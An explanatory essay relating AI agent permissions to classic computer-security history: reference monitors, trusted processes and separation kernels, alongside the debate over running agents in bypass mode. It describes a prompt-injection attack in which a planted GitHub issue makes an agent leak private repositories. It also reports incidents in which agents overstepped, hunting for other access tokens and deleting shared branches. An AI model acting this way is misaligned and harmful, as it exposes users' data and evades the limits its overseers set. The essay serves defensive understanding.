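# AI agents with broad permissions: exemption from checks or explicit policy

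## Agents, permissions and the component that checks them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools repeatedly, choosing each step itself. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mail program, a web browser, a command line or a payment system. A language model on its own only produces text, but with tools it can delete files, spend money and read private correspondence. It acts with the permissions of whoever runs it.

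Since the 1970s, computer security has dealt with programs that have broad permissions mostly by writing down what each program may do and having a separate component check every attempt. Operating systems also let some programs, called trusted processes, break the security rules because they could not do their work within them. Anyone who installs an AI agent now faces the same choice between exempting it and having something outside the agent enforce written rules.

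### From a request to an effect

A developer might type "summarise this project's issues and email the result" into a chat window. Issues are the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's page, in this case on the hosting site GitHub. The client, which is the program behind the chat window, sends the model this sentence with a list of the available tools and a description of each. The model answers with text that includes a tool call, which is a request for software outside the model to carry out an operation. The first call might name a tool for listing issues and give the project's name as its argument.

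Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, the client sends the model's call to a server, a program that queries GitHub and returns the issues. The client adds their text to the model's context, which is all the input the model uses to generate its next words. The model then produces a second call, this time with an email address and a message body. Another server passes the message to the mail system, and after that nobody can recall it.

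The model's text carries no authority in all this. Authority enters when the server contacts GitHub, because the server attaches a credential, typically an access token that the developer created some time earlier. GitHub checks the token and treats the request as the developer's own. The agent can therefore reach whatever the token can reach. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, that includes the user's private information, because the server works on the user's account. For the request above, the gap might look like this:

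| Resource | What the task needs | What credentials for the whole account allow |
|---|---|---|
| Issues in the named project | Reading | Reading, editing, closing |
| The developer's other projects, private ones included | Nothing | Reading and changing |
| Mailbox | Sending one message to one address | Reading all mail, sending to anyone |

Agents get broad permissions because people create a credential once and use it for many tasks. The credential has to cover all of them, but the needs of any one task become known only when somebody types it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a user tells a browser agent to comment on a single numbered issue. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to the site or the user's browser session. If the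 user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions.

Services can narrow the gap somewhat. A later revision of the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2026), treats credentials as input to each request and lets a server list only the tools permitted by the caller's scopes (the categories of access attached to a token). The server can then leave the tool for closing issues off the agent's list, but the scopes don't identify which of the developer's projects today's task concerns.

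### Policy, and a component to enforce it

A policy is a written statement, separate from the agent, that lists the permitted operations, the resources they may access and the conditions that apply. In the running example, a very short policy could allow the agent to read issues in this project and send one message to the developer's own address.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which recur in the argument about agents. One of the three, least privilege, means giving every program and user only the access the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it primarily because it limits the damage from an accident or error. For example, an agent without access to private projects cannot leak them, whatever goes wrong inside it.

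Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. This is hard with agents because a rule on the email tool achieves little if the agent can also post the same text to a website from a command line. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed.

They called the remaining principle fail-safe defaults. It is now usually called default deny, which means refusing whatever no rule permits. The argument for it is that a forgotten permission gets noticed, because the program fails at its work and somebody complains. A forgotten prohibition doesn't disrupt the program, so it may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

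The component that checks permissions is an even older idea. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. He was concerned about a user with a legitimate account who writes hostile programs. He proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of authorised references. The list is like a grid with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the permitted operations in the cells.

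Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two. The report then applied this standard to a real system, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register acted as a kind of reference monitor by keeping each user's program inside its own area of memory. But user programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check suspended. If the operating system itself was considered the monitor, it was far too large to analyse completely, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

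Anderson concluded from the second requirement that if a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis. An agent exempted from the check would therefore have to be shown to meet both conditions.

### Trusted and trustworthy

The trusted computing base is everything whose failure could break the security policy: the hardware, the operating system, the reference monitor and any program that the monitor does not check. "Trusted" means only that the system depends on the component. A component is trustworthy when evidence shows that it behaves as required. GCOS III was trusted because its users depended on it, but it was not trustworthy, because several teams of testers had broken through its controls.

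An agent joins the trusted computing base whenever nothing outside the model would stop a forbidden action. If only the model's training keeps the private projects out of the email, the policy is only as reliable as that training. Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as a break with earlier practice, because the older components were deterministic, whereas a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. In their hypothetical example, a monitor correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, and an attacker can look for the 1% it allows. They consider it challenging, and "perhaps impossible", to build provable defences on such a base.

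Evidence of trustworthiness was already scarce before language models. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so a proof has to cover every possible threat. Anderson likewise pointed out that if a team tries to break into a system and fails, the system's security is still unknown.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Anyone can post an issue on a public project. Suppose one of the issues in the example ends by asking whoever summarises the page to also include the contents of the developer's private projects. The agent reads this along with everything else and may comply. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an agent takes text in the data it reads as an instruction. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated such an attack, in which a malicious issue led an agent to leak data from private repositories.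 According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers considered the problem architectural rather than a flaw in the server's code.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, trace the weakness to the fact that language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. A developer cannot simply tell the agent to ignore every instruction it finds while working. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, and that a good agent which finds that one issue depends on another may rightly decide to summarise both. For them, the difference between a useful adjustment and an attack depends on how far the task changes and on the provenance of the text that changed it, meaning the record of where that text came from. Current agents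 have little reliable information about provenance.

The planted issue does harm only because the agent holds privileges that the person who wrote the issue lacks. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, after an incident described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler that recorded statistics about its own use. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save these statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

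Hardy found no bug in the code that wrote the output. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. He concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use. He proposed capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user who held none for the billing file could not direct output there.

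An agent is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect, because it can take a whole new task from a stranger's text, while the compiler took only a file name from its user. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison lists three conditions that together make this dangerous: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. An agent asked to summarise and email the issues necessarily meets the last two, and the account-wide token gives it access to the private data.

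### Four reasons for a harmful action

Agents also do damage with no attacker present. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeagerness: the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.
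- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- Prompt injection: planted instructions redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
- Misalignment: the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

In the running example, an overeager agent might send the summary to all the project's contributors because that seemed useful. A mistaken one might confuse a public mailing list's address with the developer's. An injected or misaligned agent would have a worse motive, but in each case the mail server receives a call with the wrong recipient. Anthropic therefore treats blocking the action as the defence against all four. Evidence about an agent's character applies less broadly, since an agent that ignores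 every planted instruction may still use an access token it happens to find.

AgentDojo, a test by Debenedetti and colleagues, has agents carry out office, team-chat, travel and banking tasks in simulated accounts, where some of the data the tools return contains an attacker's instructions. It measures the share of tasks an agent completes with no attack, the share of cases in which it completes the task correctly under attack, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The first version had 629 attack cases and version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) used, has 949, so results from different versions are not directly comparable. Results also depend on the attack. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the standard fixed attack never succeeded against one recent model behind a detection filter, but newly generated attacks succeeded against the same combination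 8.2% of the time.

### Exemption or policy

People disagree about how to control an AI agent's tool calls, and whether a good enough agent needs any controls at all. Some trust the agent to run in bypass mode, which has no permission prompts or other per-action checks. Others let it act freely inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and processes it can reach. A third approach is to check every tool call against written rules. A fourth is to have a second model, called a reviewing model, judge each proposed action before it runs. Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, already contains some version of all four.

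## Trusted processes in operating systems and the case against them

Anderson's reference monitor needed a policy to enforce, and the military already had one on paper. Each document was marked Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. People held clearances on the same scale and could read documents at or below their own level. Nobody could rely on the computers of the time to keep the levels apart, so the military ran a machine at only one level at a time. To change levels, operators swapped the disks and tapes, overwrote the memory and loaded a fresh copy of the operating system. Rushby (1981) reports in *Verification of Secure Systems* that a machine run this way typically did less than a tenth of its normal work.

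A machine that could safely serve every level at once was therefore worth a lot of money. The attempt to build one led to the trusted process and, soon afterwards, to the main argument against it.

### No reading up, no writing down

In the early 1970s, Bell and LaPadula at the Mitre Corporation turned the classification scheme into rules a computer could check. Their model has subjects (users and the programs running for them) and objects (such as files). Each object has a classification, and each subject has a current clearance.

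The simple security property, usually shortened to "no reading up", bars a subject from reading any object above its current clearance. Bell and LaPadula at first thought it was the whole of multilevel security. Rushby uses a text editor to explain what it misses. When someone with Top Secret clearance opens a Top Secret file, the editor runs with that person's access, which it needs to edit the file. But the editor probably came from an outside vendor, and an enemy may have tampered with it. While the user types, it could copy the file to an unclassified location, where anyone could read it without reading up.

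The *-property (pronounced "star property") closes this path. If a subject can read object X and at the same time write object Y, then Y must be at least as highly classified as X:

level(Y) ≥ level(X)

Under the "no writing down" rule, an editor with a Top Secret file open can write only to Top Secret files, whatever its code tries to do. The rule depends on the level at which a program runs, regardless of how much anyone trusts it, so it protects secrets even from hostile programs. W. E. Boebert and R. Y. Kain stressed this advantage in *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies* (1985), which Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

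### The printer spooler

A spooler stores print jobs in files and sends them to the printer one at a time. On a multilevel machine, it handles jobs from every level. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) uses it as a simple example of a program that cannot work within the two rules.

The designer first has to choose a level for the spool files. If the spooler and all its files are Top Secret, neither rule gets in the way of printing, but users with lower clearances cannot look at their own waiting jobs, even to see how far along they are. Designers therefore usually left each file at its owner's level and ran the spooler at the top level, where it could read them all. For an unclassified job, the rules then have these effects:

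| What the spooler has to do | Rule that applies | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the waiting job | No reading up | Yes |
| Delete the file after printing | No writing down | No |
| Tell the owner that the job has printed | No writing down | No |

Deleting a file counts as writing because it changes something that people at the lower level can see. A hostile spooler could read a Top Secret job, then delete some unclassified files immediately and leave others for an hour. An accomplice could read the delays as ones and zeros. A check that compares levels can't distinguish these deletions from ordinary cleanup.

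Used files accumulate unless they are deleted. Their owners could delete them, but the spooler is not allowed to signal when to do so. The specification of KSOS, a secure operating system for the US Defense Department, dealt with this by making the printer program "privileged to violate the security *-property". This made the printer program a trusted process, with permission to break a rule that covered every file on the machine, although it only needed to delete used files.

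### The case for exempting a few programs

Ford Aerospace was building KSOS (Kernelized Secure Operating System) to be compatible with UNIX. Its security kernel, a stripped-down operating system, served as Anderson's reference monitor and enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules on the software above it. Besides the spooler, the exempt programs included parts of the network interface and those that backed up and restored data.

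Berson and Barksdale, who described the project's methods, attributed trusted processes largely to a mismatch between an idealised policy and "the practical needs of a real user environment", in a passage that Rushby quotes. People have to print and make backups. If the rules don't allow this work, somebody must exempt the programs that do it or go back to running one security level at a time. Bell and LaPadula had come to a similar view, and the final version of their model included trusted processes.

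Exempting a few programs was also a large improvement on existing systems. In most operating systems of the period, as Rushby acknowledged, the privilege to bypass security controls was spread across the whole system, and the hardware usually granted all of it or none. With a kernel and a short list of exempt programs, examiners at least knew which code to check.

Boebert and Kain define a trusted subject as one with the privilege to violate the letter of a policy selectively, and its programs must be verified to keep to the policy's intent. They list the usual grounds for accepting a program that moves information to a lower security level: it moves only a trivial amount, it leaves an audit record that would expose abuse, or it acts only when an authorised person tells it to. They add that stating the intent of a policy is often hard.

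The sponsors did not expect perfect security. In *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, Walker gave the Defense Department's view in 1980 that security is "not a binary decision" and that a system might be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another. He described a user who had studied hidden channels, which let one program signal to another, for example by varying how much disk space it uses. That user could tolerate leaks at about the speed of a teletype, but not at the speed of a line printer. Walker did not discuss the spooler's exemption, but someone who weighs risks this way could accept a small, well-examined exception.

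### What the exemption did to the proof

Rushby, then at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, agreed that the spooler had to delete its files. He objected to the exemption because it undermined the reason for having a kernel.

The designers of a kernel gather all the security-critical code in one place and try to prove that it is secure. If they succeed, security doesn't depend on any other program, so nobody has to examine the editors, compilers and mail programs. But this holds only while no other program can override the kernel. By Anderson's reasoning, programs exempt from the kernel's control need the same analysis as the kernel. Someone must show that they don't abuse their privileges and that ordinary programs cannot take over those privileges.

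The verifiers therefore have to consider the kernel and its trusted processes together, and a proof about the two needs a specification of what they should do together. The Bell-LaPadula rules cannot be that specification, because the trusted processes exist to break them. Rushby cites the security researcher Carl Landwehr, who had noticed that Bell and LaPadula allowed for trusted processes but gave no technique for establishing when a process may be trusted. There was also no theory of how to combine a property proved of the spooler with one proved of the kernel. Rushby wrote that "We do not know what it is that we have to prove!" and saw no real justification for calling such systems verified.

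The problem was also practical. The KSOS contract required a security proof for all privileged software outside the kernel, and Rushby understood that nobody had produced one or would. The comparable programs in KVM/370, a secured version of an IBM operating system, were checked informally.

The kernel and the trusted processes were also hard to study separately, because each depended on how the other worked. The kernel had to let the spooler bypass its controls, and the spooler still relied on the kernel to protect it from other programs.

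Rushby quoted the KSOS team's diagnosis of a mismatch between policy and practice in support of his own case. The team had responded by exempting the programs that did not fit, but he thought the mistake was applying one rule to every component. For a spooler, the *-property is too strict because it forbids the deletion. It is also too weak, because a spooler must print the correct classification on each job, and printing a Secret document marked "Unclassified" breaks neither of the Bell-LaPadula rules. The KSOS specification did require correct markings and an audit record, but those requirements were separate from the rule the kernel enforced. Exempting the spooler from that rule removes the excess strictness but does not add the missing requirement.

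### The ACCAT Guard

The ACCAT Guard is a harder case for a defender of trusted processes, who could dismiss the spooler as a minor utility in a system whose main functions obey the rules. The Guard passed messages between two computer systems, one holding highly classified information (HIGH) and the other less classified information (LOW). Walker listed it first among the applications for which KSOS was well suited and called it relatively simple.

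The Guard passed messages from LOW to HIGH without review. For messages from HIGH to LOW, a human Security Watch Officer decided whether each could be released. The Guard therefore had to meet two requirements, both unrelated to the Bell-LaPadula rules: it had to show the officer the full text of every such message, and it could release only the messages the officer accepted.

The KSOS kernel, however, allowed information to flow only from LOW to HIGH. Every transfer from HIGH to LOW therefore had to go through trusted processes whose purpose, as Rushby put it, was to get round the kernel's fundamental principle. These transfers were the dangerous half of the Guard's work and the reason for employing an officer, but the kernel's rule did not control them. Rushby could not see what the kernel had contributed to the Guard's security. Landwehr reported that verifying the trusted processes had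 taken far more resources than planned.

The design is better evidence for Rushby's point than the overrun, because the kernel's rule forbade half of what the device was for. The overrun alone doesn't prove the point, since a device that releases classified messages would be hard to verify on any foundation. Rushby conceded this and said it would be facile to claim that his methods could remove all the difficulties, but he found it significant that a successor, the LSI Guard, did not use a kernel of the KSOS type.

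### Separate machines, real or simulated

Rushby's alternative starts from a thought experiment in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*. Each user has a private computer, the shared files are on another computer that runs only a file-server program, and the printer is on one that runs only a print-server program. Cables connect the machines, but none joins those of users at different security levels, so these users cannot leak information to one another directly. Security then depends on the cabling and the shared machines.

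Each shared machine gets a requirement that fits its work. The file server has to follow the multilevel rules. The print server has to put the right classification on each job's header page, keep one job's pages out of another's and never send one user's text back to a different user. The print server may also need the file server to delete spool files at every level. The designers specify this as a particular service that the file server offers the print server, and can work out its consequences. Rushby contrasts this with giving the spooler a general exemption from the *-property.

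Separate hardware was often too expensive, so he proposed a separation kernel, which makes one processor behave like the set of separate machines. Each program runs in its own compartment, called a regime, and can communicate with other regimes only through the channels the designers provide. The kernel contains no rules about Secret or Top Secret, and it gives the print server no special privileges.

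This makes it much clearer what somebody has to prove about the kernel. Take two regimes, red and black. Let RED(s) be everything that the red program can observe when the whole machine is in state s, and define BLACK(s) in the same way. Suppose an operation run for red moves the machine from state X to state Y. The proof must show that

RED(Y) = op(RED(X))

BLACK(Y) = BLACK(X)

where op is the operation that red would have carried out on a private machine. The red program gets the result it would have got on its own computer, and nothing changes for the black one. Four further conditions deal with input and output devices and with the choice of the next operation. Rushby called the method proof of separability.

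Useful systems also need some channels between regimes, and Rushby had a method for those too. If red writes to a shared object and black reads from it, the method replaces the object on paper with two unconnected ones. If the regimes are then completely isolated, the shared object must have been the only channel between them. Rushby (1992) reported in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that this step had recently been shown to be subtly flawed, though the method for proving complete isolation had survived close scrutiny with minor corrections.

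### Types and domains

Boebert and Kain were working on the Secure Ada Target, a Honeywell project to build a highly secure machine, and wanted to use as few trusted subjects as possible. They kept the check on classification levels and added another, called type enforcement. Every program runs in a domain, which identifies the subsystem it belongs to, and every object has a type, which describes the kind of information inside. A table sets the most access each domain may have to each type. The hardware starts with the rights the classification levels allow, removes any that the object's access list does not grant to the user, and then removes any missing from the table.

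Their main example covers the part of printing that the Bell-LaPadula rules neglect. A labeller adds the classification to the top and bottom of each page, and an output program then sends the pages to the printer. The table reads:

| Domain | Unlabelled data | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| User programs | Read and write | None |
| Labeller | Read | Read and write |
| Output program | None | Read |

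A second table controls which domains may call which others. User programs can call the labeller, and the labeller can call the output program, but user programs cannot call the output program directly. A hostile user program therefore cannot print an unlabelled page or alter a label after the labeller has added it, and none of the three domains needs an exemption.

The earlier approach to this problem was to give data a second set of levels, called integrity levels, and let information flow only from higher levels to lower ones. Boebert and Kain show that no assignment of levels works here. If the integrity of labelled data is equal to or lower than that of unlabelled data, a hostile program can change the labels. If it is higher, information must flow up at every step, so each program in the chain needs an exemption.

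The tables also split the proof into manageable parts. One proof, done once, establishes that the hardware enforces the tables. The first table then shows that only the labeller writes labelled data and that the output program reads nothing else. The labeller needs a conventional program proof that it looks up the correct label and finds the top and bottom of the page. Boebert and Kain settled for inspecting and testing the output program, because such programs are complicated and depend on the particular device.

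Type enforcement does not solve the deletion problem, though. The table can only remove rights that the level check has already granted, and the level check does not allow a Top Secret spooler to delete an unclassified file, so the spooler would still need an exemption. Boebert and Kain mention that certain domains have privileged roles and may obtain extra rights, but their paper does not describe the mechanism. The table could not limit an exempt spooler to spool files and the printer unless that mechanism left the table's check in force.

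### Channel control

By 1992 Rushby was treating type enforcement as a variation on his own approach, which he called channel control. A channel-control policy is a graph whose nodes are the parts of a system and whose arrows show where information may flow directly.

His standard example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. Plain text arrives at a red component, and a black component sends packets out. The body of each message goes from red to black through an encryption unit. The header travels through a separate bypass, because it must stay readable for the network to route the message. The policy is that information may get from red to black only through the encryption unit or the bypass.

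The Bell-LaPadula rules cannot express the encryption device's policy because the flows they permit are transitive. If information may go from Confidential to Secret and from Secret to Top Secret, it may also go straight from Confidential to Top Secret. In the encryption device, red may send to the bypass and the bypass may send to black, but red may not send directly to black. Rushby's report gives such graphs of permitted flows a formal meaning by adapting noninterference, the property that one party's actions do not affect what another can observe.

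Such a graph can also include a downgrader, a program that lowers the classification of documents. Arrows lead from Top Secret to the downgrader and from the downgrader to Confidential, but no arrow leads directly from Top Secret to Confidential. Under KSOS the downgrader would have been a trusted process with permission to break the policy, whereas here the policy includes it. The Guard can be drawn the same way, with the officer's review as the only route from HIGH to LOW.

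For the spooler, the graph would have arrows from the file server to the print server, from the print server to the printer, and from the print server back to the file server for deletion requests. It would have no arrow from the print server to any user. A hostile print server therefore could not write secrets directly into a user's files, but it could still hide a message in the timing of the deletions, because the graph does not limit what travels along an arrow. Rushby notes in the encryption example that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem.

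### Where the trust went

All of these designs still contain programs that can break security if they fail. A faulty print server can put the wrong classification on a page, and a careless downgrader can release a secret. Rushby insisted that his trusted components were more than renamed trusted processes, because they needed no privileges from the kernel and could be studied separately from it. But he also described them as trusted processes whose responsibilities had grown enormously while the kernel's had shrunk.

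Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, gives each kind of resource its own reference monitor, since reading a file and answering a telephone line require different checks, and explicitly counts every trusted component as part of the trusted computing base. He explains that few programs that manage shared resources can be left out of it, because such a program can go untrusted only if the designers can provide a separate copy of the resource for each security level and the program keeps no private records.

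Rushby illustrates the second condition with an office in which a filing clerk looks after a vault of 26 unclassified folders, all of different sizes. A Secret clerk comes six times and asks for the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest. Every request is legal, because Secret clerks may read unclassified folders. But if the filing clerk keeps a list, the numbers, read as letters of the alphabet, spell ENIGMA, and a secret word has reached the unclassified side.

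In a position paper in the volume edited by Katzke and Ruthberg, William Shockley of Gemini Computers reached a similar conclusion from the other direction, by working out how to express strong type enforcement with conventional levels. His version needed isolated domains and programs certified to move data correctly between them, and only trusted subjects could run those programs. So a designer can describe much the same arrangement as a type enforcement table without exemptions or as a set of levels with carefully certified exemptions.

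Rushby's approach limits what each component can do and specifies what it should do. A KSOS spooler under hostile control could use its exemption to copy a Top Secret job into an unclassified file. A hostile print server whose only extra service is deleting spool files could mislabel pages, lose jobs and leak information slowly through its deletions, but it could not write that copy. Examiners would also have a list of the server's duties to test it against.

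Sceptics doubted that designers could write these requirements separately, since the print server depends on the file server and both need to know who has logged in. Rushby admitted that the task was formidable, but replied that the same programs and dependencies exist inside a system with a conventional kernel, where they are harder to see. This is a fair answer to the charge that his approach makes systems more complicated, but it doesn't show that anyone can finish the specifications. In 1981 the practical evidence was one encryption device of the kind described above, which the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England had built and put into use on a pilot network. Verification was still under way, and Rushby asked for convincing demonstrations on small, useful systems.

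### Programs with one job

The Secure User Environment, the separation kernel in that establishment's designs, occupied about 5,000 words of memory on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. Rushby explains that it could be so small because it supported a small, fixed number of regimes, each running a small, fixed program. Each regime had its own devices and a permanent share of memory, and ran until it yielded the processor. The file server in his thought experiment is equally restricted, since it runs one program and users cannot add another.

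The other remedies also depend on people knowing each program's job in advance. In the Secure Ada Target prototype, changing the types, the domains or the tables relating them required installing a new version of the reference monitor, although Boebert and Kain planned to let later versions create types and domains during operation. Rushby limited his 1984 proposal to systems that support a single application and set aside general-purpose computers as more complex, though he expected many of his observations to apply to them too.

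Writing type enforcement tables was still laborious. In *Practical Domain and Type Enforcement for UNIX*, Badger, Sterne and colleagues (1995) reported that type enforcement on its own required significant administrative work and had not been widely adopted. They proposed a simpler version for UNIX, and SELinux later brought type enforcement to Linux.

An ordinary user program, such as an editor, could do anything inside its user's regime, so nobody had to specify its behaviour. Only the few programs that worked across regime boundaries, such as the spooler and the downgrader, needed detailed requirements. Designers could write these because each program did one thing, which the designers understood beforehand. An AI agent with broad permissions also works across boundaries, but its task changes with every request.

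## The view that a capable agent should act without checks

The KSOS team exempted the printer spooler because the rules forbade necessary work. Developers who run AI agents without checks give much the same reason, but they mean almost any work a person does on a computer.

In Claude Code, a user turns on bypass mode by starting the program with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Developers often call this "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In *claude code is my computer*, the developer Peter Steinberger, who writes as steipete, described using it for two months on his own Mac. He told the agent to restore a new machine from a backup disk, including the configuration files, system preferences and installed software. He also had it convert about 40 blog posts to another format, create keys for signing software and hide recent apps in the Dock.

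### Tasks nobody listed in advance

Anyone writing a policy for these requests would have had to foresee them. To restore the Mac, the agent had to read a whole backup disk, change system settings and install programs from the internet. A policy that allows all of this forbids very little, and a stricter one would have stopped the job partway.

The argument is stronger still for personal agents, which people install without any particular task in mind. Steinberger later created one, OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful with complete access to the user's digital life. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking, which its documentation calls "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* treats anyone who logs in to the program as a trusted operator, and describes approval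 prompts as a way to reduce accidents, not to isolate users from one another.

### The cost of interruptions

Ronacher (2025) writes in *Agentic Coding Recommendations*, "I disable all permission checks." He assigns the agent a job, waits for it to finish and rarely interrupts. Steinberger estimated that working without prompts saved him an hour a day. Willison explains that a coding agent solves problems by brute force, running a command, reading the error and trying something else, and that requests for approval at nearly every step interrupt this loop. He considers YOLO mode very dangerous but also "key to getting the most productive results".

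Permission prompts take up people's time and may not even make the agent safer. In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, Fisher describes approving one harmless script after another until he approves by habit. At that point he is effectively in bypass mode, but still has to sit at the keyboard.

This is a good argument against asking a person about every action. It is much weaker against a policy that software enforces, because permitted calls then go through without a prompt. Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, makes the same distinction. An employee can write and run any script, and the services it contacts check what his account may do. Fisher wants the same for agents, under the slogan "auth, not approval". The agent would get suitable credentials and could run anything with them. In the GitHub example, its token would not open the developer's private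 projects. So Fisher defends bypass mode but still wants a written policy that the services enforce.

### Intent against rules

Steinberger also trusts the agent's judgement. He compared Claude Code with Warp, a terminal program that asked for approval of each command, and found Claude "remarkably intelligent about understanding context and intent". Whether a command is right depends on what the user wanted, which a rule about commands doesn't take into account. Deleting a branch, a separate line of work in a code repository, may be what one user asked for and a disaster for another.

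Anthropic had this problem when it built a reviewing model for Claude Code. One version read only the agent's tool calls, not the user's messages, and it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Agents can misread what users intend. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A crude rule requiring confirmation before any deletion on shared systems would have caught both, because applying it doesn't require understanding what the user meant.

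### Defending bypass mode without trusting the agent

Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, adopted the same practice for a more pessimistic reason. His agent, pi, has no permission prompts. He calls the security measures in other coding agents "mostly security theater", because an agent that can write and run code can get round them. Cutting off the network would stop the agent from sending data out but would also make it mostly useless, and he thinks an agent can get round a list of approved websites too. He concludes that pi "just gives in". A summary of a later conference talk by AI Engineer (2026) reports that pi still ran without routine prompts, because Zechner did not consider repeated confirmations a sufficient security model for everyone.

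This argument doesn't assume that the agent is safe. Zechner gives pi full access without claiming that it is trustworthy, and he advises anyone uncomfortable with full access to run it inside a container, a kind of sandbox. If checks on individual commands really are futile, that is as much a reason to limit what the agent can reach as to remove limits altogether.

Steinberger relied on hourly backups and a full copy of his disk to repair any damage, and he reported no incidents in two months. Backups can restore deleted files, but they cannot undo a sent email or a leaked password. Two months is also a short trial. Even if the chance of an accident were 5% each day, about one user in twenty would get through sixty days without one, and users who lost their files are less likely to write a post recommending the practice.

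Another defence is that the owner has the right to decide. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduced an optional mode in which a second model reviews some commands. The project kept its default, saying it should protect people "without taking away operator choice". This argument is strongest when the owner risks only their own files. But a work computer usually holds the passwords and data of colleagues and customers, who had no say in the decision. OpenClaw recommends the reviewed mode for businesses and considers running without prompts useful only where the environment is already trusted.

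### What users do

Many people accept these arguments, or at least behave as if they do. According to June 2026 usage data in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that operate a computer directly.

Zechner wrote that everybody was running in YOLO mode anyway to get work done. The 25% figure doesn't show that, and it counts sessions, so a smaller group of heavy users could account for much of it. The 62% figure combines people who switched off every check with people who clicked a button to stop one kind of prompt. Neither figure separates agents running inside a sandbox from those running on somebody's ordinary machine.

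Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which run whatever program they receive. A rule that allows every Python command lets an agent use Python to delete files, contact websites and start other programs, even though the rule looks narrower than bypass mode. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

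Nearly half of these users had a written policy, and most of those policies allowed almost everything. This is equally consistent with people being unable to foresee what an agent will need and with people clicking whatever makes the prompts stop. Neither explanation is evidence that the agents were safe. The June figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making a mode with a reviewing model the default on its individual and team plans.

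### Competence, good intentions and resistance to manipulation

Someone who says that an agent is good enough to run without checks may mean that it is competent, well-intentioned, or resistant to manipulation. A competent agent understands what the user wants and foresees the effects of its actions. A well-intentioned agent has no goal that conflicts with the user's. An agent that resists manipulation isn't redirected by a stranger's text.

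An agent can have any of these qualities without the others. Hardy's compiler did its job correctly and had no intentions, yet a user got it to destroy the billing file. A very competent model with a goal of its own would also be hard to redirect, and both qualities would make it more dangerous without checks.

The four reasons Anthropic gives for agents' harmful actions mostly correspond to these claims. Honest mistakes are failures of competence, misalignment is a failure of intention, and prompt injection succeeds when the agent fails to resist it. Overeagerness is harder to match to just one, but it counts most directly against the claim that a good model understands intent better than a rule does.

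Steinberger makes more than one of these arguments. His 2025 post is about competence. In a 2026 talk, summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, he addressed manipulation, arguing that stronger models had become better at handling text from websites and emails when the software marks it as untrusted. He acknowledged that an attacker with repeated, unrestricted contact with an agent can still find openings, and that the risk comes with any agent that meets Willison's three conditions.

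### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

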